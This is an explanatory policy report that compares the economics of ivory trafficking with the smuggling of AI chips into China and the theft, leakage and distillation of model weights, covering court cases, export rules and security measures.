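Hoarding chips was profitable during the price rise of 2026, but its record over longer periods is much worse. Someone who stored an H200 server in October 2025 could have sold it for about three times as much a year later. A100s bought in Shenzhen in 2023 had lost about four fifths of their value by late 2025, and were still down by nearly half after the 2026 price rise.

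Storing chips is also more expensive than storing ivory, because a stored chip could be earning rent. At April 2026 prices, a year's rent for a B300 server in China could come to about a third of its purchase price. The server's price would have to rise by that much each year to make up for the lost rent, before counting interest and obsolescence. A tusk earns no rent, so its owner gives up only the interest. A trader who expects chip prices to rise therefore does better to buy servers and rent them out, which increases the supply of computing instead of reducing it.

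A chip hoarder also can't wait for competing suppliers to disappear. Nvidia will keep making chips and Huawei will make more of its own, so he can only hope that governments close the routes into China, and they could later reopen them. Anyone hoarding H200s on the mainland faces the constant risk that Beijing could let in the ones in Hong Kong and bring the price down. The government stockpile that Kremer and Morcom proposed would threaten hoarders in much the same way.

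The lesson about stockpiles carries over least of the three wildlife lessons. Some dealers will hold back chips for weeks or months when they expect a shortage, and users will stockpile parts they fear losing, but neither group has a reason to wait for anything like extinction.

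## Which policing methods carry over from wildlife to chips?

Governments also fight smuggling more directly by tracing seized goods, watching the places they pass through and trying to discourage buyers. Police should have an easier time with chips than with ivory, because every chip has a serial number and nearly all the restricted ones come from one company. So far these advantages have helped less than one might expect. US prosecutors say that smugglers used dummy servers to fool an inspector, and that some of the smugglers worked for the company that built the real servers.

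### Tracing tusks and chips

Tusks have no serial numbers, but investigators can trace them by their DNA. The biologist Samuel Wasser and his colleagues collected elephant dung across Africa and mapped how elephants' genes vary by location, so they can estimate where a seized tusk came from. They also look for tusks from the same elephant in different shipments. Dealers often split a pair, and if the two tusks turn up in separate seizures, the same network probably handled both shipments.

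Such pairs are rare, so the team began to match close relatives as well. Elephants live in families, and a gang that attacks a herd may kill a mother and her calves or sisters. The team found the 600 or more family matches mentioned earlier this way, and these helped tie most smuggled African ivory to perhaps three networks. A family match is weaker evidence than a matching pair, because two rival dealers could have bought from the same poachers. Still, prosecutors have a much stronger case if they can connect a dealer to five shipments than if they know of only one.

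Chips should be easier to trace than ivory, since the manufacturer can use a serial number to look up who bought the chip. But chip investigators have very few seizures to work with, while the ivory researchers had 49 large ones. Dealing in smuggled chips is legal inside China, so once a server reaches a Chinese data centre, American officials are unlikely to see its label again.

Labels are also easier to fake than DNA. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, as summarised in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun helped to set up dummy servers in December 2025. He then lied to a US Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) adds that surveillance footage allegedly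 shows Sun and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. An officer who switched the machines on and checked the chips' identities electronically would have been much harder to fool.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Rangers fit some elephants with tracking collars, but poachers leave the collar behind when they take the tusks. A chip, by contrast, could keep reporting its location for as long as it works.

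One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. Suppose a computer in Singapore contacts a chip whose owner says it is in Malaysia, just across the border. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100*t* km away. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause it. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip, but the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

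The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use some form of location check. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

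The bill may be weaker than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose a requirement, and lets it choose among location pings, "periodic" on-site audits and other methods. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but sensibly objects that audits work only if they come at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspections do. The dummy servers illustrate why. Negotiators expected to release the final text of the defence bill in December.

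Without waiting for the law, Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, Jensen Huang, who runs the company, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Software like this catches smugglers only if they can't refuse to run it. Any new requirement also won't reveal the location of older chips that lack the necessary features, including most of those already in China.

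### Guarding the source

Arresting a poacher does little to protect elephants if a neighbour takes his place, but smugglers can't replace Nvidia. Only a few companies build servers around its chips, so a small number of careful sellers could in theory stop most of the trade. In 2023, orders for 1,250 servers fell through after one company's compliance checks, which suggests that this can work. Police can help too. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors said that 400 A100 chips reached China but that law enforcement had disrupted attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s.

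The bigger cases are less encouraging. Only one of the defendants in the table has admitted guilt.

| Case | Who | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | Ting-Wei Sun, contractor | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Supermicro, United States | Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Supermicro, United States | Ruei-Tsang Chang, sales manager | Charged in March |
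| B300 servers, Taiwan | Nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro | Charged in August |
| Purchases of 917 servers, Singapore | A company executive | Charged by mid-November |
| Megaspeed, United States | The company | Under criminal investigation, with no reported charges |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States. His plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not that Liaw or Chang did. Liaw still denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel says the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Supermicro is not a defendant. It has ended Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and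 Chang.

If the charges are true, the scheme ran for more than two years with the help of a co-founder of the manufacturer who sat on its board. A senior executive at a server maker can release more than a billion dollars' worth of chips, whereas a ranger who takes bribes can open only one park to poachers. Because control over chips is concentrated in fewer hands, the authorities have fewer people to watch, but smugglers also need to recruit fewer.

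In a smaller case of the same problem, Taiwanese prosecutors say an Nvidia manager was the "key figure" who authorised the release of B300 servers that others then sent to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). Fifty servers went through Indonesia, 16 straight to China, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The prosecutors also say that staff must visit any customer who buys more than eight high-end servers. The route through Japan and Hong Kong carried exactly eight, though that may be a coincidence.

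Another 56 servers never left Taiwan, so the smugglers failed to deliver 43% of what they tried to send. If they had paid for all 56 and couldn't get their money back, the loss would have wiped out their profit at late 2025 prices, though they would still have made money at November 2026 prices.

Supermicro said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees. Wildlife investigators rarely have a supplier with sales records, security cameras and a reputation to protect. So far, such records have helped investigators build cases afterwards more than they have helped stop shipments.

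### What happened at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is a test case for whether a manufacturer can control where its products go once it suspects a buyer. The company has bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

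The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the firm in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. This timeline comes from a government statement (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company stopped supplying Megaspeed because it had resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Megaspeed told reporters that it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

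The cut-off doesn't seem to have worked. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Megaspeed received at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this finding from Bloomberg. Nvidia sells many of its chips through other companies, so a ban on its own sales may not cover chips those companies already have in stock. The records don't show who supplied this shipment or whether any of it went on to China.

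Nvidia's information about its customer was also poor. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed through partners, its figure was about 50,000 too low. It isn't clear whether these are the same 50,000 chips that Nvidia failed to find in its audit and now says it has mostly located. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had already banned Megaspeed by mid-November 2025, yet it told Bloomberg then that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and that the answer was no.

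At the Senate hearing, Huang also faced questions about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said in his written statement that he never gave her confidential information and didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

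Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. But even if Megaspeed is innocent, the case shows how little the company at the main choke point knew about one of its larger customers.

### Do smugglers just move elsewhere?

Zakouma National Park in Chad lost about nine tenths of its elephants in the 2000s. After the non-profit African Parks took over in 2010 and strengthened the patrols, poaching almost stopped. Critics say the poachers moved to places with fewer guards. Carcass counts from Zakouma can't show whether they did. Researchers would need to check whether poaching rose at less guarded sites nearby soon after the patrols were strengthened, and by more than it rose elsewhere.

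Early suspicion of chip smuggling centred on Singapore and then on Malaysia, and the recent Taiwanese case involved Indonesia and Japan. The dates don't fit neatly with the idea that smugglers fled from one country to the next. The Americans accused of ordering 750 servers in October 2023 had allegedly invented buyers in Thailand, so smugglers were already trying other countries early on. Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and smuggling would probably have grown there whatever Singapore did.

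There is better evidence that buyers change methods. When smuggled servers became harder to get, Chinese developers rented more chips abroad, which was legal at the time. Renting gave them much of the same computing power without bringing chips into China. The ivory trade has no equivalent, because buyers can't use a tusk remotely.

Chip smugglers can probably also shift their operations more easily than poachers when enforcement blocks them. A gang driven out of Zakouma has to find another herd, whereas a broker needs a new company, a website and a plausible-sounding buyer. If guarding one route blocks 100 servers a month but 60 of them reach China another way, the net reduction is only 40 a month.

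### The rule of November 2026

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to address both kinds of displacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

To limit rentals, the rule requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The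 limit is therefore around 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of them whose networks let them work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without crossing it, provided those sites had no other Chinese customers. Splitting the chips up this way would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would matter much less for running a chatbot, since each site can answer its own share of the questions. The rule may therefore restrict training more than everyday use.

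It also applies when operators change their plans. For example, an operator that bought chips for European customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company later, even if someone else exported them. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule aims to limit smuggling by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have all featured in smuggling cases. The list does not include Japan, which the Taiwanese smugglers also allegedly used.

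The shipping requirement should be easier to avoid than the limit on rentals. It covers only certain countries, much as a patrol guards one park, so a smuggler can look for a sixth country. The limit on rentals applies based on who the customer is, so a company from Shenzhen gains nothing by renting in Kenya instead of Malaysia, unless it hides its identity. The exemption for American customers may be another weak point. In the Florida case, the alleged front was a fake property company in Tampa. American shell companies could now become more valuable to smugglers, depending on how carefully exporters check who owns them.

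After two weeks, there is little evidence of how the rule works in practice. The resale of B300s outside China and the small fall in rents suggest that some data centres believed they would lose their Chinese customers under the rule. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's government was still assessing the rule, which could end the region's data-centre boom. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a Malaysian investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported AI hardware, but that investigation began before Washington announced the rule. Any effect on smuggling will take months to appear in customs records. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

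### Putting buyers off

Holden and colleagues could compare enforcement with campaigns against demand without knowing much about ecology, because how fast elephants breed makes no difference to the comparison in the hunting model. At a fixed price, the elephant population settles at *c*/(*pq*), which was about 55,600 in the earlier example. Cutting the price, *p*, by 20% would raise that to 69,400, and so would raising the cost of an expedition, *c*, by 25%. A government with $1 million to spend needs to know only whether it would be cheaper to cut the price by 20% through advertising or to raise the cost of an expedition by 25% through patrols.

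Daniel Challender and Douglas MacMillan argued in "Poaching Is More than an Enforcement Problem" (2014) that policing is essential but can't save valuable species by itself, because rising prices and poverty keep giving people reasons to poach. Strict bans can also increase profits and attract organised criminals who know how to evade them. Challender and MacMillan wanted governments to give local people a stake in protecting the animals, then lower prices through regulated trade and farming, and eventually reduce demand through marketing.

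Their diagnosis fits chips quite well. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in semiconductors, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". But their remedies suit chips poorly. Farming rhinos could satisfy buyers without killing wild ones, but the US government doesn't want Chinese companies to have the computing power at all. It even restricts the memory and machines that Huawei needs to make substitutes. Advertising is also unlikely to reduce AI companies' demand for computing power.

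The Chinese government reduced demand for ivory by closing the country's legal ivory market at the end of 2017, and it could do more to reduce demand for banned chips. It already discourages purchases of Nvidia chips, but it does so because it wants a Chinese chip industry and distrusts American hardware, not because it supports the US controls. It has mostly discouraged purchases of legal chips such as the H200, so its policy can raise demand for banned chips while lowering demand for licensed ones.

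Chinese customs officers now check for smuggled high-end chips, which helps the United States for as long as the Chinese government thinks Chinese companies can manage without them. If Huawei fell too far behind, the government could quickly relax the checks. A destination country that checked for smuggled ivory because it wanted elephants to survive would have no such reason to relax them.

### How much can BIS do?

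BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the agency in the 2027 financial year. Gerut reports that this would double the workforce for export controls. The requested budget would buy about 140 B300 servers in Shenzhen at late November prices, and it equals about 4% of the $11 billion in suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026. Congress has also approved an extra $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, and BIS can hire new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

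The agency's recent penalties and forfeitures total nearly $420 million, less than a tenth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware, though those purchases may have been legal. More importantly, Applied Materials and Cadence, which owed most of that money, have assets to seize and American business to lose, unlike a broker with a rented office in Southeast Asia.

BIS's cases are also slow. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, and Sun pleaded guilty that October. By then, a chip that reached China at the start could have been in use for three years, a large part of its useful life.

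Governments can sell confiscated AI servers to lawful buyers, which gives these seizures an advantage over seizures of ivory. At American prices, a B300 server would bring in about $550,000. Governments often crush confiscated ivory to keep it off the market, and Midgette and Gore suggest that this may help traffickers keep prices high. A dealer in durable goods normally competes with everything he has already sold, so he benefits when some of it is destroyed.

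A larger budget will also achieve little if officials don't act on what they learn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

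## What changes when the restricted good is a set of model weights?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so theft can't deplete the supply as poaching does. In the hunting model, each animal costs more to find than the one before. With weights, the first copy may take skilled people months to steal, but every later copy costs almost nothing to make.

### One thief and ten buyers

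Suppose a thief has the weights of a leading model, and ten companies would each gain $5 million from using it. Making and sending a copy costs $100. If buyers couldn't resell the file, the thief could sell ten copies and collect $50 million.

Now suppose a second thief has the same file. If the first asks for $5 million, the second can win all ten customers by asking for $4.9 million. The first can then drop to $4.8 million, and so on until the price is close to $100. Both would earn more if they agreed to keep the price high and split the $50 million. But either could nearly double his income by secretly undercutting the other, and no court would enforce the agreement. With many sellers, such an agreement is even less likely to last.

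A thief who starts as the only seller soon has competitors, because every buyer can copy the file and resell it. Once one company has paid $5 million, the other nine can buy from either that company or the thief. They know this, so they wait for the price to fall. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) proves more generally that even a seller who begins with a monopoly on some information earns a significant amount from at most one buyer.

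The thief can earn more by selling to only one company. Suppose one of the ten would gain $20 million if none of its rivals had the model.

| How the thief sells | Price of a copy | Thief's income |
|---|---|---|
| To ten buyers who can't resell | $5 million | $50 million |
| To ten buyers who can resell | $5 million for the first, then about $100 | About $5 million |
| In competition with one other thief | About $100 | Almost nothing |
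| In competition with many sellers | About $100 | Almost nothing |
| To one exclusive buyer | $20 million | $20 million |

In practice the exclusive buyer would pay less than $20 million, because he can't check that the thief has deleted his own copy. If he sees an even chance that the thief will also sell to his rivals, cutting his gain to $5 million, the file is worth $12.5 million to him.

Ali and colleagues found that the seller can recover the lost income by selling tokens that are worthless in themselves and releasing the information only after every buyer has paid. In the example, the thief would collect $5 million from each company before sending any of them the file. A publisher with a good reputation could take advance orders this way, but ten companies are unlikely to send $5 million each to an anonymous criminal.

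A company or government that steals weights for its own use avoids all these problems. It doesn't have to find or trust a buyer, and it keeps the full benefit of being the only outsider with the model. So the most rewarding thefts probably involve no sale, and therefore no price.

The exclusive buyer pays an extra $15 million because he can use the model against rivals who lack it. Like a collector, he pays more when fewer people have the file, but this isn't rarity value, which is what people pay for rarity apart from a thing's use. Restricted access can still raise the price of weights a great deal, consistent with the first link in the wildlife argument. After a theft, however, each sale creates another possible seller and lowers the price, the opposite of an extinction spiral.

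### Selling something the buyer can't inspect

The economist Kenneth Arrow described another difficulty in 1962. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. For example, a chemist who has found a cheaper way to make a dye can't explain the method to a factory owner before the sale, because the owner could then use it without paying. Patents and confidentiality agreements help honest sellers, but a thief can't go to court to enforce an agreement.

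Arrow's problem is less severe for weights than for a recipe, because a thief can run the model on his own computer and let the buyer test it with questions without handing over the file. The buyer still can't be sure that the answers come from the stolen weights, since the thief might be passing the questions to a publicly available model. That doubt would be smaller for an unreleased model that gave better answers than any public one.

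A buyer who pays first may receive nothing, and a thief who sends the file first may never get the money. Criminals who trade other goods sometimes ask a third person to hold the payment until both sides are satisfied. With weights, that person would need to examine the file to settle a dispute, and could then copy it.

### The record of leaks and thefts

There appears to be no documented price, asked or paid, for the stolen weights of a frontier model, meaning one close to the best available. Perhaps nobody has stolen such weights, or thieves have kept them to use themselves or sold them in secret. We would expect little open trade in any of these cases, so we can infer almost nothing from the lack of a price about how much theft there has been.

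The closest thing to a price for stolen model weights is an asking price for stolen code. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP took 450 code repositories from the French AI company Mistral and offered them for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said the five gigabytes of files included code for training and running models. Mistral said the hackers had not reached its core repositories or its research systems.

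TeamPCP offered to sell to just one buyer and invited Mistral to be that buyer. If nobody paid within a week, it would publish everything. Anyone who only wanted to read the code could wait a week, so paying made sense only for Mistral or for a buyer who wanted to be the sole holder. Even so, the $25,000 asking price was less than 1% of what a smuggled B300 server cost in Shenzhen that November. Because it was only an asking price, and for code that Mistral considered peripheral, it is a poor guide to what a frontier model's weights would sell for.

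When model weights have leaked, they have been free to download. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then people had passed them on. In January 2024, a file that appeared online turned out to contain an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leaker seemed to be after money, which is one reason not to expect the theft of weights to track their price closely.

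The best-known prosecution for stealing AI technology concerned the hardware and software used to train models, rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Anyone who obtained them would have learned something about building the machines that train models, but would not have had a trained model.

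Ding didn't sell the files in any market, and if he gained anything from them, it was a better career. Prosecutors said he began taking them while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. A Chinese firm called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, which planned to build a computing platform like Google's.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade secret convictions stood.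 The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of this length might not deter a thief who could sell weights for anything like $20 million, but a judge could well punish the organised theft of a frontier model more severely.

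### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes both complaints.

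The US government took up the accusation. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

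The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and told reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

Distillation is cheap compared with smuggling. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be 16 billion tokens. At $25 per million, the price Anthropic charged for output from its top model in April 2026, they would cost $400,000. One smuggled B300 server cost about eight times as much in late November. The accounts would have averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough for many accounts to pass as those of ordinary customers.

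The complaints are good evidence that people tried to copy American models on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much the copying achieved. Just Security considers it clear that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but a count of exchanges can't show how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without them. A company that distils a model still has to train its own, which takes chips and skilled engineers, and the result usually lacks some of the original's abilities.

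A company that can get part of a model's ability through distillation for $400,000 has less reason to pay millions for the stolen weights.

### How quickly do stolen weights lose their value?

Some developers publish the weights of their models. Epoch AI found, using its own index of model ability, that the best of these open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

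Suppose a company would earn an extra $10 million a month from having a model as good as the best closed one. If it can download an equally good open-weight model in four months, stolen weights are worth at most $40 million to it today. After a month of negotiating with the thief, they are worth at most $30 million, and after four months they are worth nothing to the company. Ivory, by contrast, can gain value in storage, and even A100 chips took years to lose their value.

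The gap may be wider than Epoch AI's figure. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably more reliable. At $10 million a month, a gap of 8 to 10 months would make the stolen file worth $80 million to $100 million.

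Thieves could also take a model before its release. If the developer planned to release it in two months and an open-weight model would match it four months after that, the thieves would have a six-month lead over open-weight models. This probably makes unreleased models the most tempting targets.

Stolen weights can still be worth buying after an open-weight model scores as well on tests. A government might want to study a rival's model to learn how the systems that depend on it could fail, and that knowledge would be useful for as long as people kept using the model.

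Commercial thieves have less to gain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that even a government could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it would have fewer chips than OpenAI and higher costs per answer. He allows for exceptions, such as a model that nobody else offers. Ordinary criminals don't seem to be seeking stolen weights either. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors dark-web forums, found that most criminals there would rather misuse an existing model than build their own, and that they mainly discuss frontier models and uncensored open-weight ones.

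The gap may be short partly because of copying. Anthropic and the US agencies accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both publish their models' weights, of distillation. If the accusations are true and American developers stop the distillation, open-weight models could fall further behind. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, which would make theft more attractive.

### Why seizures do so little

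When customs officers stop 56 smuggled servers, the buyers don't get them. Seizing model weights is less effective because they can be copied. If police seize one of ten copies, anyone who has one of the other nine can replace it in an afternoon.

Under the break-even formula, smugglers would have to charge ten times what each item costs them if the authorities caught 90% of all shipments, leaving out bribes and fines. A smuggler who pays $550,000 for each server would have to charge $5.5 million, while someone selling copies of a stolen file that cost them $100 each would have to charge $1,000.

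Tracing helps a little. A developer can give each authorised holder a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file shows where it came from. Mensch said the Mistral file that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark of this general kind. A watermark can help identify the person responsible, much as the DNA in a tusk can lead police to a trafficker, and it may make others more careful. But it doesn't remove the leaked copies from anyone's computer.

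Punishment is the part of ordinary enforcement that still works, because the threat of prison deters a thief no matter how little his copies cost to make. But investigators have to find him, and an intelligence officer working from his own country has little to fear from an American court. Most of the effort must therefore go into preventing the first theft.

### Protecting weights before a theft

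*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual starting point for discussing how strongly model weights should be protected. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
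| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable intelligence services in their top-priority operations |

RAND advised developers to keep weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and plan for disloyal employees. It thought that nobody could reach level 5 at the time, and that developers would need governments' help to do so.

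Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that ties stronger security to more capable models. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced new protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, including a requirement that a second person approve some kinds of access. The company designed them mainly to stop criminal groups and said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow such a policy, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. But developers choose the protections themselves and can rewrite the policy, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they follow it.

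Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, would be a terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. At a billion bits per second, a thief could copy it out in a little over two hours. If the systems limited the rate to a million bits per second, copying it would take about 93 days, giving the developer three months to notice. If open-weight models were four months behind, one would catch up about a month after the thief finished.

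Delay therefore helps protect weights more than wildlife. A patrol that keeps poachers away from a herd for three months only postpones the danger, since the ivory will be worth as much afterwards. If a developer keeps its weights safe for the first few months, thieves have much less commercial reason to steal them.

### Does US law control the export of weights?

At the end of 2026, US export rules have no category for model weights and no general licence requirement for them, though they had one on paper for almost two years.

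BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That many calculations would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days, if each chip manages 400 trillion a second in practice. BIS also told cloud companies to be careful when helping foreign customers train such a model, since the customer could easily send the weights abroad afterwards. Owners could keep the weights of the most advanced American models in other countries only under strict security conditions.

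The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS had evidently accepted that there is little point in restricting a model's weights when anyone can download a better model. If open-weight models were four months behind closed ones, a closed model that needed a licence when it was released in January might no longer have needed one by May.

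In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's auditor, GAO, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not formally repealed it. BIS repealed it in a November 2026 rule that, according to Morrison Foerster, also removed several related licence exceptions.

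In between, the US government briefly restricted two models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to provide them to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had long held that letting foreigners download software is an export but letting them use it on an American server is not, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

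*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department then allowed certain trusted partners to have them, and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks". The government could presumably send another such letter. Other export rules, such as those on dealings with blacklisted foreign companies, may also cover unpublished weights.

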